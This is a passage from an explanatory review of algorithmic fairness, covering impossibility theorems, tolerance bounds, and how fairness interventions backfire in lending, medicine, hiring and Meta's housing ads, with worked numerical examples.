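5. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone without it has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

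If the base rates are equal, the third step gives the same equation for both groups, and many values of x and y satisfy it. Giving everyone the base rate as a score always meets the conditions, but such a score is useless. Equal base rates don't guarantee that a good score will meet them, as Hedden's coin example showed.

Equal selection rates conflict with both of the other group measures. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so the averages can't match if the base rates don't. With equal error rates, the gap in selection rates is:

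gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the two-group example, the gap is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points, which is the difference between the selection rates of 50% and 32%. The gap disappears only if the tool flags people with and without the outcome equally often, which would make it no better than random selection.

### An accounting identity

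The impossibility theorem doesn't say how badly a tool has to violate the conditions. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply this with an equation for yes-or-no outcomes. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is not calibrated within each group:

weighted miscalibration + weighted error imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share

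*Miscalibration* is how much the groups' chances of the outcome differ at the same score. *Error imbalance* is how much their average scores differ among people with the same outcome. Each gap gets more weight when it involves many people and both groups are well represented among them. The difference in group share is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

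The tool in the two-group example can be checked by hand:

1. Of all the people it flags, 560 out of 820 have the outcome, so a flag counts as a score of 0.683. Of those it doesn't flag, 140 out of 1,180 have the outcome, a score of 0.119. The mean squared error of these scores is 0.1505.
2. Group A supplies 500 of the 700 people with the outcome and 500 of the 1,300 without it. The difference in share is 0.714 − 0.385 = 0.3297.
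3. The budget is 0.1505 × 0.3297 = 0.0496.
4. The error rates are equal, so error imbalance is zero and miscalibration has to account for the whole budget.
5. Among flagged people, the chance of the outcome is 80% in group A and 50% in group B, a gap of 0.30. The weight is group A's share of the flags × group B's share × the share of everyone flagged, or 0.0976.
6. Among unflagged people, the gap is 0.141 and the weight is 0.1441.
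7. Miscalibration is 0.0976 × 0.30 + 0.1441 × 0.141 = 0.0496, as required.

Now suppose a better tool wrongly flags only 40 people in group B instead of 160, which gives both groups a precision of 80%.

| | Equal error rates | Equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.1505 | 0.1185 |
| Difference in group share | 0.3297 | 0.3297 |
| Budget | 0.0496 | 0.0391 |
| Part due to miscalibration | 0.0496 | 0.0231 |
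| Part due to error imbalance | 0 | 0.0160 |

The second tool is more accurate, so there is less unavoidable disparity between the groups. Some of that disparity is now unequal error rates. The rest is still miscalibration, because an unflagged person has a 20% chance of the outcome in group A and 5% in group B.

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness go together in such predictions. The group shares are fixed for a given population, so a change that doesn't affect accuracy can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. A change that lowers accuracy increases total unfairness.

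This is true of the total, but the total can be misleading because gaps in opposite directions cancel. A small total can hide two large gaps that hurt different groups. Accuracy here is measured by the mean squared error of the scores, which can improve while the share of correct decisions stays the same. Someone who cares much more about one kind of gap than another may also reasonably accept a larger total to close the gap they care about.

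Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation on the COMPAS data. They trained four types of model with varying numbers of features and adjusted the scores to be calibrated overall. As they added features, the models became more accurate and total unfairness fell, closely matching the equation. Since the equation was already proved, the match is reassuring only about their estimates.

A second experiment was more informative, because the equation doesn't determine how much a fairness method reduces accuracy. The experiment tested methods from two widely used software toolkits, and those that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and raise the total. It also tested a model trained with a penalty for unequal average scores among people with a new arrest. Increasing the penalty narrowed that gap but raised both miscalibration and the total.

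### Can a list of measures certify fairness?

Smola and Smola (2026) argue in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of measures can certify fairness. If they are right, a regulator could not ensure fairness by choosing a few compatible measures and certifying every tool that passes them.

A fairness measure can be treated as a comparison of averages. For equal selection rates, each person counts as 1 if flagged and 0 if not, and the tool passes if both groups have the same average. For equal error rates, the test compares the groups' averages only among people with the same actual outcome.

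A small example shows the problem. Suppose a regulator checks that two groups have the same average score and the same share of scores above 0.5:

| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of group B | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Both groups average 0.5 and have half their scores above 0.5, so the tool passes both checks. But an employer who selects everyone above 0.7 will interview 25% of group A and 50% of group B. A third check at 0.7 would detect this, but with five possible scores, another pair of groups could pass all three checks and still differ. In general, m checks impose m linear equations on the difference between two groups' score distributions, and the requirement that shares add up to 100% adds one more. With m + 2 possible scores, some nonzero difference always satisfies them all.

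The general proof uses geometry:

1. Represent each group's data by a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions, chosen so that two groups have the same vector only if their data have the same distribution. Let δ be the difference between the two vectors.
2. Each check corresponds to a direction in this space. The gap it finds is the dot product of that direction with δ.
3. A tool that passes every check on the list has a δ at right angles to all of those directions.
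4. If the groups' data differ, δ isn't zero. A new check in the direction of δ itself finds a gap equal to the length of δ, so the tool fails it.

The argument applies to a list of any finite length, and it doesn't need unequal base rates.

This implies unfairness only if any difference between the groups' data counts as unfair, which is hard to accept. If one group of applicants is taller on average, a check for equal average height will fail whatever the tool does, even if the tool ignores height. Hedden's two rooms contain different coins, so some check would fail there too, but the algorithm treats nobody unfairly because of their room. Smola and Smola themselves write that whether a difference matters for a decision depends on the application.

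Someone who cares about particular measures may also need to check only a few. A tool that either flags people or doesn't has one selection rate and two error rates in each group, so three comparisons are enough to show that these rates are equal, if the auditor has enough data. The theorem matters more for scores to which different users can apply different thresholds, because equal error rates at a few thresholds don't guarantee equal error rates at the rest.

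Adding checks to a list can leave very little unchecked, even where the list can't be complete. Smola and Smola measured how much of the difference between groups remained after the best possible checks, which compare the groups along the directions in which the data vary most. On the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after two of these checks.

### Allowing small gaps

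The impossibility theorems are about exact equality, but an auditor with a sample of a few hundred people couldn't confirm exact equality anyway. In practice, a regulator might accept a gap of a few percentage points. For yes-or-no decisions, a bound from Smola and Smola gives the least inequality that a useful tool needs in its selection and error rates:

gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

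The tool in the two-group example is exactly at this limit, with 18 points on both sides. COMPAS is far above it, with a combined gap of 45 points where the limit is only about 3.5. That limit follows from two facts: the true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by 27 points for Black defendants and 29 for white defendants, and the base rates differed by 12 points. This calculation leaves out precision, which would have differed more between the groups if the error rates had been equal.

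Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, looked at small gaps in several measures at once. Suppose a regulator lets the false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy each differ between groups by up to γ. If the base rates differ by g, with g at least 2γ, the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that remain possible is:

4γ/g − 4γ²/g²

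With a five-point tolerance, this is 97% for a base-rate gap of 12 points, as in the COMPAS data, and 56% for a gap of 30 points. With no tolerance, it is zero.

They found no such formula for precision in place of accuracy, so they had a computer count the possible combinations on a grid. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With five points, many combinations remained when base rates differed by less than 20 points. At the COMPAS base rates, for example, Chouldechova's formula allows the following:

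| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 65% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 50% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 28.5% | 23.8% |

This doesn't contradict the theorem for scores. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But unless the tolerance for missing those conditions is very small, base rates can still differ considerably while prediction is well short of perfect.

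These counts cover rates that are arithmetically possible, but a builder still has to find a model that achieves them. A tolerance in percentage points can also allow a large relative gap. In the two-group example, a tool with 80% precision that catches only 25% of the people with the outcome has false positive rates of 6.3% in group A and 1.6% in group B. These rates are within five points of each other, but a person without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

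Bell and colleagues then searched five real datasets for a set of people that a tool could flag with a precision of at most 70% while meeting all three limits. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates were 21% for women and 24% for men, they found such a set at every number of flags they tried. For diabetes in Bangladesh, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, they found one only when the tool flagged 5% to 10% of people. For results in a Ukrainian-language exam, they found none, though boys' and girls' base rates were only six points apart.

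The search used the true outcomes to choose whom to flag. It shows that a fair set of flags exists in the data, but a model that has to predict the outcomes might not find it.

### Calibrated scores, equal errors

Another way to avoid the conflict is to require calibration for the scores and equal error rates for the decisions. The theorem for scores rules out calibration together with equal average scores, but two groups can have different average scores and still have the same share above a threshold. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out when both requirements can be met.

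The tool in the two-group example can do it. Instead of giving every flagged person the same score, it reports each group's actual chance of the outcome:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score in group A | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Score in group B | 0.50 | 0.06 |

These scores are calibrated within both groups. If a court flags everyone with a score of at least 0.4, it flags the same people as before, so both groups still have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. The court uses one threshold for everyone and doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

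In general, the threshold must be higher than the chance of the outcome among unflagged people in every group, and no higher than the lowest precision in any group. Here, that means above 20% and no higher than 50%. A court with a 60% threshold would flag nobody in group B. More informative features make these requirements easier to meet, because they allow more accurate decisions.

Reich and Vijaykumar adjusted the COMPAS scores in this way, with a threshold of 54%, and eliminated the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender, using an American survey to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. The table shows the lender's approval rate among people who were able to pay.

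| | More educated | Less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model, all features | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated scores, equal true positive rates | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate model, sensitive features removed | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Their method cost the lender 3% more than the most accurate model. The common practice of removing sensitive features cost 14% more and led the lender to approve fewer good borrowers in both groups.

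The conflict between precision and error rates remains. In the two-group example, flagged people still have different chances of the outcome depending on their group, and the average score among people with the outcome is 0.68 in group A but 0.41 in group B. The method also makes scores less precise, partly at random, which changes who ends up above the threshold. This resembles the loophole that Corbett-Davies and Goel described, in which a bank ignores what it knows about some applicants.

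### Outcomes with more than two values

The theorem for scores assumes that each person either has the outcome or doesn't. Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict can disappear if the outcome is an amount. In a version of their example, borrowers repay some share of a loan, and every share from 0% to 100% is equally common. The lender can tell from its records only whether a borrower will repay more than half.

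1. The lender predicts 25% for everyone in the lower half and 75% for everyone in the upper half. These are the correct averages.
2. Group A makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half. Within each half, group membership has nothing to do with repayment.
3. Group A therefore repays 70% on average and group B repays 30%.
4. A prediction of 75% means the same average repayment in both groups, so the predictions are calibrated within groups.
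5. Two people who repay the same share are in the same half and get the same prediction, so there is no error imbalance either.

The lender's predictions are imperfect, but they always place a borrower in the correct half, and the groups differ only in how many of their members fall in each half. Such accuracy is unlikely in real data. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns if a group's share of people rises or falls steadily with the outcome and average predictions change no faster than the outcome does. The example doesn't meet the second condition, because average predictions jump from 25% to 75% as repayment passes one half.

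The conflict largely remains when outcomes have more than two categories. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves that a tool cannot have both equal error rates across groups and predictions that mean the same thing for each group if the groups' outcomes differ and at least one prediction can go to people of every true category. A tool meets this last condition if, for example, the people it rates "medium risk" can include some from every outcome category.

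### When people respond to the rule

All the results so far treat base rates as fixed. But if a tax office audits people it suspects of cheating, some will decide to pay what they owe. If behaviour changes enough, the base rates could become equal, which is one of the exceptions to the theorem.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model this with people who choose whether to comply with a rule. Complying has a personal cost c, which varies from person to person and is negative for those who would rather comply anyway. A favourable decision is worth r, the *stakes*. The tool gives it to compliers at the true positive rate and to others at the false positive rate, so a person complies if:

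c ≤ r × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The designer first equalises the error rates, partly by making some decisions at random, and then sets the stakes so that the same share of each group complies. With equal base rates and equal error rates, precision is equal too. Penn and Patty prove that the designer can always do this without discouraging anyone from complying, but may have to make the same decision worth more to one group than to the other.

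They give three numerical examples with normally distributed costs. "Before" is the share of each group that would comply with no reward.

| Costs in group X | Costs in group Y | Before, X and Y | Stakes | After, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, SD 1 | Mean 1, SD 1 | 50% and 16% | Higher for Y | 50% |
| Mean 0, SD 2 | Mean 1, SD 1 | 50% and 16% | Equal | 84% |
| Mean 0, SD 2 | Mean −1, SD 1 | 50% and 84% | Equal, but punish compliance | 16% |

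In the first example, complying is consistently harder for group Y, so only unequal stakes can close the gap. In the second, a large enough reward closes the gap with the same stakes for everyone. In the third, equal stakes can close the gap only by making compliance disadvantageous, so both groups comply less.

The model doesn't fit decisions about things people can no longer change, such as a past conviction or a disease. For other decisions, the designer would have to know how hard it is for each group to comply, which is usually hidden. Some institutions already attach different consequences to the same decision, as when a court scales fines to income. But a court that set different penalties for Black and white defendants to make a risk score pass two statistical tests would be much harder to defend.

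## How fairness interventions backfire and what else they cost

Because the fairness measures conflict, an organisation must choose which one to enforce, and enforcing any of them can hurt people. The harm is a *perverse effect* if it falls on the people the measure's supporters wanted to protect, such as low-income borrowers who end up with worse credit after a rule forces a bank to lend them more. Harm to anyone else is a cost, which may be justified, as when a hospital moves appointments from patients who barely need them to patients who need them badly.

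### Levelling down

Suppose a hospital screens the two groups of 1,000 people from the earlier example for cancer, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B have the disease. The screening tool detects 90% of the cases in group A and 70% in group B. The hospital wants equal true positive rates, and could get them in several ways:

| | Detected in group A | Detected in group B | Cases found, out of 700 |
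|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 90% | 70% | 590 |
| Lower A's rate | 70% | 70% | 490 |
| Meet in the middle | 80% | 80% | 560 |
| Raise B's rate | 90% | 90% | 630 |

All three changes satisfy the measure. Lowering group A's rate to 70% leaves 100 more cancers in that group undetected without finding any more in group B. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off, with no gain to the other, is called *levelling down*.

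No doctor would choose this, but fairness software can shift predictions in that direction without anyone intending it. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains why. The software usually selects the most accurate model among those with equal rates. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least where the prediction was uncertain, and both groups contain such cases. The software therefore flags more of the uncertain cases in the worse-served group and fewer in the better-served one. Closing the whole gap by improving detection in group B would mean changing more confident predictions, which would reduce accuracy more.

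Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Both narrowed the gap between groups by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. The usual reports show only the gap, so a user would not notice that one group's rate had fallen.

These tests don't show pure levelling down, because the worse-served group gained something. Some loss to the better-served group is also unavoidable when the number of places is fixed, as with jobs or scanner appointments. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that aren't needed for the worse-served group to gain, and they think such losses can rarely be justified, least of all in medicine.

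Lowering detection in group A is wasteful but isn't a perverse effect as defined here, because the hospital was trying to help group B. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues found cases where a fairness intervention also harmed the worse-served group (*Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, 2022). They trained neural networks to recognise features of faces in photos, with a penalty for differences between men's and women's true positive rates. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap but also lowered accuracy for the group whose accuracy was already lowest. None of the existing methods they tested improved accuracy for the worst-off groups.

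Their explanation is that large networks fit their training photos almost perfectly. The networks make hardly any errors on either group in training, and the gap appears only on new photos. A penalty based on the training data therefore has no gap to correct and can't move errors from one group to the other. It can still shrink the gap on new photos by making the network worse overall, since a network that guesses at random has the same true positive rate for everyone. The researchers did better by generating extra training images for the group with the lowest accuracy. Their explanation doesn't apply to simple models of noisy records, such as reoffending data, because those models make many errors on their training cases.

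### Meta's housing ads

Some of the best evidence from a system in use comes from advertising. In 2022 Meta settled a US Department of Justice case accusing it of discriminating in how it showed housing ads. Meta agreed to make the mix of sex and estimated race in each ad's audience more closely match that of the population the advertiser had targeted. It does this by changing the bids it places on the advertiser's behalf, so that an ad reaches an underserved group more often or an overserved group less often.

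Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought 36 pairs of identical ads, budgeting $20 per ad. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched on Meta's adjustment to reduce discrimination. In all 18 pairs used to measure race, the mismatch between the actual and the expected audience fell from more than 10% to less than 10%. But the adjusted ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a given number of people rose by 12%.

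The researchers expected Meta to show one of the ads, for a hair product, mainly to Black women. In four of six comparisons by race or sex, the adjusted ad reached fewer people in both groups. If this happened with a real housing ad, the adjustment would have the perverse effect of reducing the number of people in the underserved group who heard about the home.

The experiment was small, and the two ads in each pair went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the differences. The losses also seem to come from Meta's method rather than from the goal of a balanced audience. An alternative that Imana and colleagues call budget-splitting reached more people in every group than Meta's method did, and it cost advertisers less.

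### Loans that borrowers can't repay

Requiring a bank to approve the same share of each group looks like a safe way to help the group with fewer approvals. But a loan that someone can't repay leaves them worse off. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this through credit scores. In their simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150. For a borrower whose chance of repayment is ρ:

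expected change in score = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, while one with a 50% chance loses 37.5. The break-even chance is two thirds.

If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank makes money only on borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. A profit-maximizing bank therefore stops lending before its loans start to lower borrowers' expected scores.

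Suppose a disadvantaged group has 1,000 members. Of these, 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 300 have a 70% chance and 500 have a 40% chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants first:

| Loans made | Expected defaults | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | +10.5 |
| 500 | 110 | +12.75 |
| 700 | 230 | +0.75 |
| 750 | 260 | −2.25 |

Left to itself, the bank makes 200 loans to the disadvantaged group. The group's average score rises most at 500 loans, so some pressure to lend more would help. But if the bank approves 75% of a better-off group and has to match that rate, it makes 750 loans to the disadvantaged group, and that group's average score falls. The bank could instead equalize the rates by approving fewer people in the better-off group, but if that group is much larger, this would cost the bank more than the extra defaults would.

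Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times that profit, the bank was so cautious with everyone that equal approval rates didn't lower the average. Equal true positive rates didn't lower it in either case.

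They also prove that each of these two measures can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how scores are distributed. Requiring equal true positive rates can even lead a bank to lend less to a disadvantaged group, if the bank already approves a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's. Both measures are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how many people in the group would repay, because some of the extra loans then go to people it was wrong to refuse.

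The model assumes that a refusal has no effect on anyone's score, and it ignores every part of a person's welfare except that score. Someone who borrows to buy a car and gets a job because of it may be better off even after a default. The changes of 75 and 150 points are also assumptions, so the simulation shows how the harm could arise but doesn't show that it has happened.

### Ignoring group membership

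Removing sex or race from a model's inputs, which many people think fairness requires, can hurt the group it is supposed to protect. Suppose that among defendants with a particular criminal record, 60% of the men and 40% of the women would reoffend, and that 80% of these defendants are men. A model that doesn't use sex gives all of them a score of 56%. If the court jails everyone above 50%, it jails the women too, although a model that used sex would have scored them at 40%. Similarly, in the COMPAS data, women with a high-risk rating reoffended less often than men with the same rating.

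Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, found the same problem in a model of diabetes risk, which they trained on survey data from 18,000 Americans. Earlier research suggests that patients benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. A model that doesn't include race estimates a 1.15% risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient of a certain weight and height, so the doctor wouldn't screen them. The actual diabetes rate among Asian patients with that score is close to 2%. Doctors using this model would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients, although those patients could expect to benefit. They would also screen about 9% of White patients for whom the costs outweigh the benefits.

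A model that includes race can do similar harm if doctors must then equalise its results across groups. With a single risk threshold of 1.5%, they would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. Screening the riskiest 85% of each group would require thresholds of about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Missing the same share of diabetics in each group would require nearly the same two thresholds. Under either rule, an Asian patient with a 2% risk would go without a useful test.

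The harm to each of these patients is small on average, because the benefits and drawbacks of screening are equal at a risk of 1.5%, and 2% is only slightly higher. There may be good reasons to keep race out of medicine despite this harm, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention the danger of encouraging the belief that races differ biologically.

Hiding other information can also backfire, because people guess at what is hidden. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters hoped the laws would help people with records and narrow racial gaps in employment, because Black men are more likely to have a record. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested this by sending about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws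 took effect.

Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without one, so the question was a barrier for applicants with records. But among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants went from receiving 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants to receiving 43% more. The likely reason is that employers who could no longer see a clean record assumed that Black applicants were less likely to have one. Laws that remove the question can help applicants with records while hurting Black applicants who have none. The experiment measured callbacks, not hiring, but it is strong evidence because the researchers assigned race and criminal record at random.

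### Parity on paper

Sometimes an organisation closes the gap it measures without closing the real one. Meta's settlement counts an ad's total views rather than the number of people who see it. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The settlement also lets Meta miss the 10% target for race on 19% of its larger housing ads. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so if housing ads are similar, Meta could comply while leaving most views unadjusted.

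Biased labels can hide a gap more thoroughly, because they distort the test as well as the model. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with data from an earlier field experiment on age discrimination, in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to American employers and varied the applicants' ages. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the older ones, although their résumés were equally good.

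Sariola and colleagues trained models to copy the employers' decisions. To make the models fairer, they deleted older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Amsterdam used a related method, reweighting, on its welfare model. Sariola and colleagues then compared the two age groups' false positive rates, counting a false positive whenever a model chose someone the employer had not called.

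1. Without the correction, one model's false positive rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for younger applicants.
2. After the correction, it was 3.1 points higher for older applicants. The bias against them seemed to have disappeared and even reversed.
3. But the test still treated the employers' decisions as correct. Because the résumés were equally good, fair employers would have called back the same share of each age group.
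4. The researchers therefore changed labels in the test data until the shares matched, starting with the decisions that age had probably influenced most.
5. Measured against these labels, the corrected model still favoured younger applicants, by 4.2 points. For a neural network, the gap was 9.5 points.

Some of the younger applicants whom the model had chosen no longer counted as correct choices, and some of the older ones now did. The size of the gap depends on which labels the researchers changed, and they had to estimate which decisions age had influenced. The models also predicted callbacks poorly, with AUCs of about 0.58 and 0.59 before any correction. Still, the measured bias reversed direction even though the model stayed the same, so an employer that checks a model against its own past decisions can't rely on the result.

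A ratio between groups can improve even as a tool treats every group worse. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a Fairlearn tool that leaves the model unchanged and chooses a separate threshold for each group. In one test, on loans from the American company Lending Club, the original model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The new thresholds brought the ratio to 0.97, or almost equal rates. But they also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from less than 4% to about 40% in every income group. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would turn away at least ten times as many low-income applicants as before.

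The fairness requirement may not be the main cause. The tool also set thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which leads to more flags when defaults are uncommon, and Narla didn't test that change separately.

Across eight such evaluations, the tool narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 points. The five failures came from measurement problems. In four, the result depended on groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, and in the fifth, the tool had set its thresholds using the same cases the model was trained on. Where the gap had been below 5 points, the tool widened it in three of four cases, though never by more than 2.2 points. An organisation with almost no gap therefore has little to gain from the tool and may widen its gap slightly by using it.

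Equal overall results can also hide problems within a process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined seven stages of hiring through Barcelona's public employment agency. Men and women had statistically indistinguishable results overall, despite substantial disparities within those stages. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that a résumé screener may appear unbiased simply because it is bad at judging candidates.

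### Accuracy and public safety

Even when a measure helps the people it is supposed to help, it can harm others. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward County data to estimate how fairness requirements in bail decisions would affect public safety. They compared rules that would each jail 30% of defendants. The safest rule used one risk threshold for everybody. Compared with it, requiring equal detention rates for Black and white defendants would increase violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and requiring equal false positive rates would increase it by 7%.

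The increase occurs because the court must use a different threshold for each group. To keep the total number of people in jail the same, it releases some higher-risk people and jails some lower-risk people. With equal detention rates, about 17% of the people in jail would have gone free under the single threshold. If the victims of the additional crimes mostly belong to the group the measure protects, part of this harm is also a perverse effect. The estimates rely on arrest records, so they may be too high if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct.

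Other trade-offs are much milder. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss their hearings. Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. If the city maximizes appearances, 730 more people appear and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. If it gives Black residents half the rides, 710 more people appear. Many cities would probably accept 20 more missed hearings for a more even distribution, though whether they should is a value judgment.

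### Privacy and consistency

An organisation can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, but people may not want a bank or a social network to record their ethnicity. Meta asks users for their gender but estimates their race from surname and postcode. It also adds random noise to some of its figures to protect users' privacy. Imana and colleagues note that the noise makes the figures less accurate and harder for the settlement's outside reviewer to verify, which makes it harder to check whether Meta is keeping its promise.

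The conflict is smaller when only an auditor holds the group data, or when the data comes from a sample of people who agreed to provide it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary.

Equalizing rates across groups can also mean treating individuals unequally. Under the equal screening rates described above, a doctor would test a White patient with a 2% risk of diabetes but not an Asian patient with the same risk. Using a different risk threshold for each group can also create legal problems, as Liu and colleagues point out for lending.

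Some tools also use chance. Sometimes no single threshold produces exactly the required rate, so Fairlearn's tool chooses at random between two. Narla noticed this when repeated runs of the same program gave different results. Fixing the random seed made the results repeatable, but the decision for an applicant whose score falls between the two thresholds still depends on the seed. Whether this wrongs the applicant depends on the earlier question about arbitrary decisions, and Creel and Hellman answer that question differently for a single lender than for a whole industry.

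### When fairness costs little

In *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2021), Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani tested whether making models fairer reduced their accuracy in real public programmes. The programmes covered education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. Each could help only a limited number of people and used a model to choose them. The researchers adjusted the choices so that people in need had a more equal chance of selection in every group. The gaps between groups shrank substantially, and the models remained about as accurate at finding people in need.

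This doesn't contradict the estimates for bail. A programme with limited places can swap people close to the cut-off and lose little, because their scores are nearly the same. The loss grows when people with very different scores must be swapped, as happens if a court requires equal detention rates for groups with different risks. The loss also depends on the model. In Narla's tests on law school data, three models each cut the racial gap in selection rates by about 96%, but one lost one percentage point of accuracy while the others lost 15 and 16. The switch to balanced accuracy may again explain part of this.

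An organisation may also be able to close a gap by improving the tool for the group it serves badly. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. In the cancer example, a minimum detection rate of 90% would force the hospital to find 40 more cases in group B and give it no reason to miss any in group A. The hospital would probably have to accept more false alarms or pay for better data. For lending, Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the loans that most raise the disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on the bank's lost profit. With the numbers above and a generous enough limit, the bank would make 500 loans, the number at which the group gains most.

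These options fit with Elzayn and Goldin's identity, under which a more accurate score leaves less total unfairness to distribute. Searching among equally accurate models can also sometimes narrow a gap without losing accuracy.

In *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the philosopher Sina Fazelpour argues that even a real trade-off between two numbers need not be a conflict between the values they represent. Fazelpour gives three reasons, which examples from earlier in this account can illustrate:

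- The numbers may measure the values badly. Rotterdam's labels counted honest mistakes as fraud, so a model that matched them less closely might have been better at finding real fraud.
- The model is only one part of a decision. The university's admissions officers seem to have paid little attention to modest differences in scores, so a small loss of accuracy there may not have affected who got in.
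- Effects change over time. A bank that approves some applicants its model would reject loses money at first, but it learns whether the model was wrong about them.

Fazelpour's argument is a good reason not to treat every loss of accuracy as a loss to society, but it doesn't remove all conflicts. If the diabetes scores are correct and the 1.5% threshold is right, equal screening rates leave some people without a useful test, and measuring the same patients better won't change that.

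### Is the claim proved?

Simple examples show that each of the common fairness measures can have perverse effects. A bank that refuses everyone satisfies equal selection rates, equal error rates and individual fairness. If it used to lend to some members of a disadvantaged group, those people are now worse off.

Calibrating scores can also cause safe applicants to lose loans. Suppose the bank in the earlier example had first scored each person five points above their true risk. The 500 safe applicants would have had scores of 10%, below the bank's limit of 15%, and received loans. If the bank then calibrated its scores by scoring everyone at the group's average risk of 20%, it would refuse all 1,000 people, including the safe ones.

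Liu and colleagues prove that the group can end up worse off under equal approval rates or equal true positive rates even when the bank acts sensibly and makes as much profit as the rule allows.

A fairness rule can't backfire by lowering a group's average outcome if it requires that average to be at least what it would have been without the rule. But an organisation can only estimate what would have happened without the rule, and some members of the group may be worse off even if the average rises. A minimum detection rate is easier to check but offers less protection, since a hospital could meet it by flagging everyone and sending healthy people for needless scans.

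The common fairness measures can certainly backfire, but nobody has counted how often they do. The harm from equal approval rates was found in a simulation, and the diabetes figures come from a model that the researchers built. Ban the box is the clearest case involving real employers, but it restricted what people could see and didn't change an algorithm. By contrast, Narla's tool narrowed most of the large gaps, and Rodolfa and colleagues improved fairness in every programme they studied.

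## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm

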